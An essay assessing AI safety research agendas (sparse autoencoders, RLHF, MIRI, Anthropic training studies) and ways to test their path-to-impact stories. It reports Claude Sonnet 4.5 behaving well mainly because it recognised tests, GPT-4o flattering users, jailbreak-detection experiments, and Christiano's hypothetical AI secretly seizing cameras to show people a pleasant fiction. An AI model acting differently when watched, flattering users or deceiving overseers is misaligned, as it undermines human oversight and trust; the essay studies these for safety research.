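People usually discover that a link in a path-to-impact story is false only when someone tests it. Researchers have now tested important links in several well-known safety agendas that began with clear stories. The people behind these agendas rarely numbered their links, but they wrote enough for others to reconstruct them.

### Sparse autoencoders

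Interpretability researchers hoped to understand neural networks by studying their simple units, called neurons, one at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

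A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rebuilds the first network's activity from a much longer list of units, called features, of which only a few can be active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept. Their path-to-impact story had roughly five links:

1. Networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so people can't read the neurons directly.
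2. An SAE separates the concepts into features that people can read.
3. These features include the concepts that matter for safety, such as deception or harmful intent.
4. With the features, people can do useful things that simpler tools can't do.
5. Developers use them to find and fix dangerous models.

The links fit together well because link 2 solves exactly the problem in link 1. SAEs also kept working on the largest models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling them up one of its two main goals.

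Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

Link 4 was the first to undergo several rigorous tests. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team tested whether SAEs could help recognise harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying). They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which pattern of activity accompanies harmful requests. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features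 should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about twenty features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

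SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. They think they could probably have found the problem without SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them, and that the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong rival method.

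The story's coherence did not predict this. The argument that SAEs would do better on unfamiliar prompts was reasonable, and the people who made it knew the subject well. Bushnaq's measurement was a better warning because it suggested that SAEs were losing information the model needed.

### The turn to practical tasks

The Google DeepMind team stopped prioritizing SAEs and later gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said that in the first six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs, it had learned little about whether they were the right approach. It had mostly measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt a network's activity from a small number of features, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be. The team learned far more once it tried to use SAEs for specific tasks.

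The team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the company's usual tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the best pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

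This was a real use of a model's internals for safety. A few months earlier, in August 2025, Christopher Potts had defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* but admitted that he had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, for instance, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody fixed it by studying its internals. Google DeepMind acknowledges a possible flaw in the Sonnet result, which is that the pattern researchers subtracted might have contained something related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused some of the 8%, though the team doesn't think this happened.

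Critics objected to the new approach for opposite reasons. Ngo thought it relied too much on path-to-impact stories, and repeated his argument that nobody can predict the uses of an important discovery. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argued that it didn't have enough of a story. Full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, but this critic couldn't see what larger plan the practical work would serve. The team now had better evidence for the early links in its story, but the critic thought the story had become weaker.

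Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Gao also pointed to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, which are fairly large model components, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain similar behaviours with about six much smaller parts, but only in models it has trained to be easy to interpret.

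Gao admits that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. One commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, because a person would have to examine the whole system to rule out hidden structure that might invalidate an explanation.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In 2025 Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". A year later, several groups questioned the first step of the SAE story.

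Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread that evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in one open language model have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

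Other researchers found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In the safety tasks tested in *Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

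If Cammarata is right, researchers built SAEs to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist. The story would be just as coherent, because link 2 is a good answer to link 1 even if link 1 is false.

Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Part of the evidence has also been challenged. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's prediction error rose by just 2.9% when only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons were kept in the parts being tested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. It found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, 21.5% instead of 37.9%, but about twenty times as many for each piece of text. So even if people can read individual neurons, a large model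 may use far too many for them to read.

An evaluator would therefore have judged ambitious interpretability promising in 2023, poor in 2025, and better again by late 2026.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and looked back on it in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

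The story was roughly that researchers would show that a model can learn from an affordable amount of feedback, then make the method work on language models. Once developers adopted it, researchers could study where it fails on real models, especially when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. They would then build stronger methods on top of it, such as debate, before much more capable systems arrived.

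The first step in the story held up when tested. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. The first experiments were "surprisingly successful". Christiano then hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of a stronger method by the end of that year, but both took about two and a half times as long as he had planned.

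RLHF was adopted far more widely than most safety researchers could hope for. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. But its story had been no more coherent than those of ideas that were never adopted. The sceptics had doubted that the method was affordable, which only an experiment could settle.

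The dispute is about a consequence the story left out, which is that a model that does what people want is a better product as well as being safer in some ways. One commenter on Christiano's essay thought RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, and that this success did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought other training methods would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was easy to use and they hadn't realised how good language models had become.

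Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing when they discussed the numbers. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that, or 2% to 5%, and guessed that this could bring forward AI as capable as people by one or two weeks. The commenter thought the extra money went more directly towards such AI and did three to five times as much harm per dollar, which would make the speedup three to ten weeks.

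Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. He thinks the benefits were larger, because researchers can't easily study the harder problems of alignment until they have a basic method running. He gives no figure for these benefits, so readers can't compare them directly with the days lost. Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference to safety either. Christiano replied that developing something sooner matters, even if someone else would have done it later.

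In the discussion of Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, Ngo said he was still confused about whether RLHF was good, bad or neutral on balance. Shah thought that engineering work of this general kind substantially reduces risk on average, though any piece of it could do harm.

The arguments for and against RLHF as a safety agenda are both coherent, so an evaluator couldn't have used coherence to tell which was right. The argument against it is that better-behaved models attract customers, customers attract investment, and investment leaves less time to make AI safe. Both arguments start from the same technical success, so an evaluator couldn't have used that success to choose between them either.

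### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants to know how to aim future AI systems reliably at chosen goals. According to a 2024 update from MIRI, it focused from 2013 on Agent Foundations, a theoretical programme about what agents are and how they reason. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research that involved much more engineering, while continuing the older work.

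Developers train today's AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers to improve its performance. MIRI hoped to find another way of building capable AI that would make its reasoning easier to follow. MIRI would then have to make this approach practical and show that people could aim the resulting systems reliably. The developers of the first generally intelligent systems would also have to use the approach before anyone built such a system by gradient descent.

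The project struggled with the first of these steps. In late 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, though not all of it on this research.

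Soares didn't know whether the underlying theory was wrong, the subject was too hard or his team had carried out the work badly. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon they expected very capable AI, so they thought it better to look for other plans.

Outsiders could hardly have judged how coherent the details were, because MIRI kept most of this work private. But they could see from the outline that the plan was extremely ambitious, since it required a new way of building AI and developers willing to switch to it. MIRI knew this too, and Soares wrote that his team had reasons for hope "despite the obvious difficulties". The parts of the plan fitted together, but it was a warning sign that success required several unlikely things.

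Soares's verdict doesn't cover MIRI's older theoretical programme. In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism as one of two theoretical projects that made up its most interesting public work of the year. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for reasoning when all the hypotheses you are considering may be false. Ngo says that research of this kind and mechanistic interpretability are the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Nobody has yet used infra-Bayesianism to align a powerful AI system, so its path to impact remains untested.

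### Teaching Claude directly and indirectly

Suppose a model misbehaves when it faces a certain kind of ethical dilemma. A natural plan is to train it on similar dilemmas with good responses, so that it learns to behave well in those cases and then applies the lesson to others. This story is short and coherent, and its first step is easy to test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared this plan with less direct ones, using older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on the test, but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a different task from facing one itself, and this cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Models also improved when they were trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which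 explains how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

An evaluator comparing the two plans beforehand might well have preferred the direct one, because advising others requires an extra step from giving good advice to acting on it. The direct plan also had a weak step, from behaving well in familiar cases to behaving well elsewhere, but it was easy to take for granted. The direct plan would have seemed to work if the researchers had looked only at the test that resembled the training.

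These results come from particular models and tests, so they don't show that indirect training is generally better. They also don't show whether the improvement would last in systems much more capable than the ones Anthropic tested.

### A review of 23 grants

Four stories are too few to give a base rate. The closest thing to one is Nuño Sempere's review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers grants from two rounds by a fund that supports AI safety and other work on the long-term future. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

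Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two relevant forums, then judged how well the project had gone. The review was deliberately quick and relied mostly on public information. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
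| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, but 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and those grants received about 41% of the money. Sempere found little information about six other projects. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere at first assumed that such projects had failed, but follow-up showed that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

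Success here means doing roughly what the funder expected, which is much easier than reducing risk. For example, Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, or otherwise changed society. The figures also include grants for work other than safety research, such as one that supported a community centre in Moscow.

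Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do much better. The review doesn't compare success with the quality of applicants' stories, but someone could attempt this for the later round. The Long-Term Future Fund published its reasoning for that round in *April 2019* (2019), and a person who didn't know the outcomes could rate how coherent that reasoning was. The comparison would still leave out everyone the fund rejected.

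### Why the record gives no success rate

How many of the four agendas succeeded depends on what counts as success. RLHF achieved its first technical aim and developers adopted it, but people still dispute whether it reduced risk. SAEs did poorly at detecting harmful requests but helped researchers discover unexpected things inside models, such as signals of whether the model recognises a person or place it knows facts about. If success requires an undisputed fall in the risk of catastrophe, none of the four has succeeded so far.

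There are also too few cases to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if these four were a random sample and two had clearly succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. For Sempere's 11 out of 23, the range is about 27% to 69%, before allowing for mistakes in the ratings.

These examples also aren't a random sample. RLHF became famous because companies adopted it, and SAEs because so many researchers worked on them. MIRI's programme is a known failure because its leaders publicly admitted that it had gone badly, which most people with a failed project have little reason to do. Even in the large field of SAE research, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted "surprisingly few negative results" about practical tasks. A smaller agenda can fail without anyone outside it finding out.

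The outcomes may change too. Cammarata's findings could revive the hope of understanding whole networks, or fail to hold up in larger models. Researchers may yet build on RLHF to align systems too capable for people to judge, and MIRI's older theory could prove useful decades from now. Because waiting for final results would leave no cases to count, an evaluator who uses today's results may have to reverse some judgments later.

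The biggest gap in this evidence is that all four agendas had coherent stories. Nobody has collected a comparable set of agendas without coherent stories, so we can't tell how such agendas would have done.

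## Methods for testing a path-to-impact story, and the evidence for them

Evaluators can test a single story even without that comparison. The table lists seven ways to do this, from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are rough estimates, and none of the evidence on outcomes comes from AI safety agendas.

| Method | Rough cost | Has anyone tested it on outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Training in probability | Under an hour for each evaluator | Yes, in forecasting world events |
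| Scoring separate questions first | A few extra minutes per proposal | Yes, in hiring |
| Searching for failure | An hour or two for a premortem, months for a thorough search | Barely: one part of it, on quiz questions |
| Comparison with a reference class | An afternoon if records exist, months if not | Yes, in construction |
| Process tracing and contribution analysis | Days or weeks | No, they rest on argument |
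| Dated predictions with a stopping rule | Months, plus the price of the experiments | Only indirectly |
| Paying for results afterwards | The whole cost of the research, plus a premium for risk | Partly, with prizes for inventions |

### Training in probability

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency paid for tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to receive less than an hour of training or none. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones.

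The tournaments used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. The gain was largest in the second year and smaller in the last two.

In the first year, a third group took scenario training instead. They practised imagining more possible futures, drawing decision trees, questioning assumptions and describing the best and worst cases. This training helped in the tournament, although Tetlock's scenario exercise had done harm. It may have helped because the trainers also taught people that the probabilities of competing outcomes must add up to 100%.

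Two analyses of that year differ on which training worked better. Chang and colleagues looked at 384 forecasters who had each answered more than 30 questions, and found improvements of 10% from probability training and 11% from scenario training, which is no real difference. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) analysed a larger sample of about 1,600 people, including some who worked in teams, and found that probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a gap between them of at least this size would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The larger sample deserves more weight, but the gap was small. Chang and colleagues report that the organisers then merged the two courses, so data from later years can't settle the matter.

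In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that compared the event with similar past cases scored 0.17 on average, against 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box and 0.49 for those of untrained forecasters. Forecasters chose when to make such comparisons, so they may have made them mostly on easier questions.

The tournament questions had clear answers and stayed open for an average of 102 days, but an evaluator of a safety agenda may wait years for an answer or never get one. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues also found that the most accurate forecasters updated their forecasts often, whereas a grantmaker usually decides only once. Training can't supply missing knowledge about AI, but it takes so few resources that even a modest gain would justify it.

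### Scoring separate questions first

A reviewer who enjoys reading a proposal may rate everything about it more highly, including the chance that AI companies will adopt the method. Psychologists call this the halo effect. To limit it, reviewers can score each question separately, without seeing one another's scores, and judge the proposal as a whole only after they have finished.

In the 1950s, Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. The combined ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old free-form interviews had, and so did the final overall impression. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled decades of hiring research and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also differ in other ways, such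 as asking everyone the same questions, so separate scoring may account for only part of the gap.

Discussion can still be useful after everyone has scored privately. In the forecasting tournaments, people in teams were more accurate than people working alone, but in Baig and colleagues' study, discussion did not increase agreement among the safety researchers.

Averaging a panel's scores can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose the panel gives five links of the debate story a 90% chance each and the remaining link a 1% chance. The average is 75%, but the chance that all six hold is about 0.6%. Funders run the same risk when they average scores for relevance, novelty and feasibility.

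Separate scoring can't help if reviewers lack the knowledge to answer the questions. Reviewers in the study of 43 language-technology ideas scored novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness separately, yet none of the scores clearly predicted the corresponding score after the experiments. Reviewers of safety agendas have far fewer past outcomes to learn from than hiring managers, who have seen thousands of people succeed or fail at similar jobs.

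### Searching for failure

People who explain how something could happen tend to become more confident that it will. In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members instead imagine that the project has already failed, and each writes down why before they compare notes. Because everyone is supposed to find problems, nobody has to worry about seeming disloyal.

Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem in 2010 on a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. But they didn't test whether the plan would work, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Imagining a failure may make people overestimate its probability, just as imagining a success does.

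There is slightly better evidence for arguing the opposite case. Mellers and colleagues describe considering contradictory evidence as one promising way to improve probability estimates, citing a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered quiz questions and said how sure they were. Writing down a reason against their answer made their confidence more realistic, while writing one in favour did not. A funder could ask a critic to write the case against a safety agenda as a story of the same length as the applicant's, so that both sides have the advantage of a narrative.

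Paul Christiano's research method is to propose a way of training AI, then try to think of any plausible story in which that training produces a system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects or changes the proposal and starts again.

For example, suppose an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose the future they like best. If the AI understands the world better than they do, it could find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows a pleasant fiction. People would choose that plan because the fiction looks better than any real future. Christiano didn't know whether this would happen in practice, but he counted it against the approach because nothing he knew ruled it out.

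One such story is enough because he was looking for a guarantee that a method is safe. Such a guarantee claims that the method works in every plausible situation, so a single plausible failure disproves it. A success story can't establish the guarantee because it describes only one situation in which the method works. An applicant could write a hundred success stories and still miss a situation in which the method fails.

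The counter-story has to be sound, though. Christiano once imagined an AI that learned to simulate the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on. He then noticed that this was impossible, since a computer can't fully simulate itself in such detail. The proposal briefly seemed safe, but he found a more realistic version of the story that raised the same problem.

Most funders don't need a guarantee, so how much a counter-story matters to them depends on how likely it is. If the evaluator gives the failure a 2% chance, it lowers the agenda's chance of success by at most two percentage points, but at 40% the agenda needs a new plan. Christiano's method can't be used to estimate these probabilities. Failing to find a counter-story doesn't prove safety either, since the searcher may have lacked imagination. He expected that, at best, researchers would have convincing arguments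 and some years of looking for a failure without finding one. Nobody has yet tested whether proposals that survive such a search do better in real systems.

### Comparison with a reference class

People planning a project usually picture its steps and estimate how long each will take or what it will cost. They give too little weight to how other people's projects turned out, so their plans are too optimistic. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call this the planning fallacy.

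Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a three-step remedy. The planner finds a set of similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and judges where in that distribution the new project belongs. This might help because, in Flyvbjerg's records, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than forecast and attracted 51% fewer passengers.

Kahneman worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum. Each member privately estimated how long it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway, took eight more years, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.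 Making the estimates independently hadn't prevented the error, because everyone had made the same mistake. The expert had known the relevant facts but didn't use them until someone asked.

In 2003 the British government began requiring this kind of comparison for large projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 transport projects approved after the change and found that they cost an average of 5% more than planned. An earlier government review of 50 other large public projects, spanning two decades, had found 38%. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of project or from better construction methods.

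Park therefore made a second comparison, with 68 American transport projects whose planners didn't use the method. British planners had set budgets that should have been enough half the time, and 62% of their projects stayed within them. American planners had set budgets that should have been enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of their projects stayed within them. This is good evidence that the method makes budgets more realistic. However, the method does this partly by making budgets larger, so the comparison doesn't show that the projects themselves went better. Park also left out cancelled projects, which may have been the worst ones.

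*Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* also favours the method, which it found more accurate for both cost and time than two standard techniques when tested on real projects. A dissenting study, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed officials as they used the method to draw up a budget. It concludes that trying to remove bias altogether is futile, because people can't turn a vague project into a cost estimate without some bias.

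Reference class forecasting predicts averages better than single cases. The British projects Park studied ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A funder with fifty safety grants would therefore learn more from a reference class than a researcher choosing one agenda for a whole career would.

Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and new research has the same problem. One candidate comes from *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), which followed 101 papers published from 1979 to 1983. Every paper had clearly stated that its finding might lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease, so each had at least the beginning of a path-to-impact story. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had reached a randomised trial, and 19 had a trial with favourable results. Five were licensed treatments,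 and only one was in wide use.

The base rate is 27%, 5% or 1%, depending on whether success means a trial, a licence or wide use. Suppose an evaluator applies these figures to a safety agenda whose coherent story has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is generous. The agenda's chance of success would be about 53%, 14% or 3%. The choice of base rate matters far more here than the quality of the story. Medical research may also be a poor guide to AI safety, since new treatments have to pass years of trials, while AI companies can change their training methods in weeks.

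A reference class is most useful when the new case resembles the past cases about as closely as those cases resemble one another. *Taboo “Outside View”* warns that people interested in AI now use the term "outside view", which originally meant this kind of comparison, for many looser kinds of reasoning. It recommends dropping the term and saying exactly what one is doing. That would make it harder for an evaluator to pick a class because it gives the answer they want and then call the result objective.

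An evaluator can get around the problem by choosing a reference class for each link instead of for the whole agenda. Companies have often had to decide whether to pay for a safety measure, so the evaluator can find a rough base rate for link 5 of the debate story, adoption by developers. Link 2, about debaters far more capable than their judge, has no past cases, so the evaluator has to rely on theory and experiments.

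### Process tracing and contribution analysis

Political scientists often study events that happened only once, such as the start of a particular war. In process tracing, they work out what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then look for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these tests by what passing or failing them implies about the explanation. Two kinds are especially useful for path-to-impact stories.

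A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, though a false one may pass too. Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which somebody drugs a stable boy by putting opium in his curry. Holmes reasons that the culprit chose a night with curry for dinner, because a milder dish would not have hidden the taste. A stranger seen near the stable had no control over the menu, so he fails the test. The people who planned the meal pass it, but passing doesn't prove that any of them is guilty.

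A false explanation is unlikely to pass a smoking-gun test, but a true one may well fail it. The name comes from finding a suspect with a gun that has just been fired. Most murderers are never caught that way, so a suspect without a gun may still be guilty.

We can apply both kinds of test to the debate story. If debate helps people find the truth, judges who watch a debate should answer more accurately than judges who see only the question. This is a hoop test, because it would be strong evidence against the story if they didn't. A smoking gun would be a model trained on debates pointing out an error in its own argument that the judge could never have found, and losing as a result. A model that had learned only to persuade would be unlikely to do this. But a truthful model might never make such an error, so not seeing this behaviour would be only weak evidence against the story.

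Likelihood ratios can express the difference between hoop tests and smoking-gun tests. In an invented example, an evaluator starts by giving a link a 30% chance of being true. A true link passes the hoop test 98% of the time, and a false one passes 60% of the time. A true link passes the smoking-gun test 20% of the time, and a false one passes 1% of the time.

| Test | Chance that the link is true after a pass | Chance after a failure |
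|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 41% | 2% |
| Smoking-gun test | 90% | 26% |

Coherence works like a hoop test, since many agendas that will fail also have coherent stories. An evaluator should therefore reject stories that contradict themselves and look for other kinds of evidence for the rest, rather than give extra credit for greater coherence.

Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, and in a 2019 note he recommends later work that replaces them with degrees of probability. Good smoking guns are also hard to find. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for programme evaluators, evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rarely available.

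Contribution analysis is for programmes that are already under way. Mayne designed it for managers who can see that something has improved but don't know whether their programme was the reason. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, he sets out six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect, and how sure the answer needs to be.
2. Write down the path-to-impact story, with its assumptions, its risks and any outside influences.
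3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Decide which links are strong and which are weak.
5. Look for new evidence on the weak ones.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the process if necessary.

Mayne calls a link weak if there is little evidence for it, its logic is poor, its risk is high or people disagree about it a lot. How much of the chain an evaluator has to check depends on what people already know. For a vaccination programme, it may be enough to confirm that nurses gave the injections, because earlier research has shown that the vaccine works. No AI safety method has an equally reliable link between doing the work and reducing the danger, so an evaluator would have to check much more.

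This could correct the common mistake of crediting a finished agenda for a result that may have had other causes. If AI models became more truthful after a company adopted debate, the cause might be debate, better data or a change in the company's instructions to its models. In step 2, the evaluator lists these possibilities before giving debate the credit.

The weakness is in step 6. If an author may revise the story whenever evidence contradicts it, no evidence can refute it, so evaluators should keep the original version and count the changes. Both methods also depend on someone's judgement of how likely a false story would be to pass each test. Collier and Mayne defend the methods with reasoning and examples, but neither reports an experiment on whether people who use them reach more accurate conclusions.

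### Dated predictions with a stopping rule

Researchers can usually explain away a disappointing result, for example by saying that the model was too small or the task was unsuitable. To prevent this, the researcher and the funder can choose an early link in the story and agree in advance on an experiment to test it, a date, a probability of success, and a result that would end the project. Someone with no stake in the agenda should judge whether that result has occurred.

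A researcher working on debate might predict with 80% confidence that, by the following December, judges who watch debates will be at least 10 percentage points more accurate on a named set of questions than judges who don't. Funding would stop if the improvement were under 2 points.

An early test can save a lot of money even if it is imperfect. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agenda would cost $1 million a year for five years and has a 20% chance of working. After the first year it is given a test, which it has a 90% chance of passing if it would eventually work and a 30% chance if it wouldn't. If the funder stops after a failed test, the expected cost falls from $5 million to about $2.7 million, while the chance of success falls only from 20% to 18%.

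The best evidence for committing in advance comes from psychology, where some journals decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues reported that 44% of these studies supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Researchers may choose this format for their riskier ideas, but the gap is so large that unwelcome results must often go unpublished or get altered under the usual system. This is only indirect evidence for stopping rules, since nobody checked whether funders who used stopping rules backed better research.

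The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group that Christiano founded, has partly done this. It hopes to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing the model's internal structure, without waiting to see a catastrophe. One of its researchers published a list of what the plan needs and said which parts were unsolved. He wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single interesting example of how to find structure in a model and use it to improve such estimates, that good simple examples would be a big success, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This warning is unusually candid, but it gives no date and doesn't say how much failure would be too much. ARC could turn it into a stopping rule by naming five simple problems and promising to drop this part of the plan if it had solved none of them in two years.

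The medical findings that had not led to a published study in humans within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to do so, which gives a rough guide to how long to wait. AI safety researchers may not have that long, and nobody has worked out a similar figure for their field.

Strict deadlines can also end good work. A funder who stopped funding at the first missed date would have ended RLHF, which ran far behind Christiano's schedule before AI companies adopted it. It would be safer to review a project when it misses a date and stop it automatically only after a bad result.

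Researchers can also protect themselves by choosing easy targets, as some of the AI agents in Kanke's experiment did. Asking for a probability helps, because the funder learns little from a prediction that everyone already gives a 99% chance. Even an honest success on an early link is weak evidence about later ones.

### Paying for results afterwards

A funder can avoid judging stories in advance by paying only for research that has already worked. Applicants then gain nothing by exaggerating, and their choice of projects reveals what they believe. If a project costs $100,000 and the reward is $500,000, it makes financial sense only for someone who thinks it has at least a 20% chance of success.

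The search for a way to find longitude at sea, in which Galileo's good story came to nothing, shows the appeal of prizes. In 1714 the British parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method shown to work at sea, so it didn't have to decide whose theory was best. The clockmaker John Harrison eventually received most of the money, but he needed decades to perfect his clocks and lived partly on advances from the board that ran the competition. Few researchers can work for years without pay, so somebody still has to choose whom to support in the meantime. If investors do this in return for a share of the reward, then they, rather than the funder, will have to judge the path-to-impact stories.

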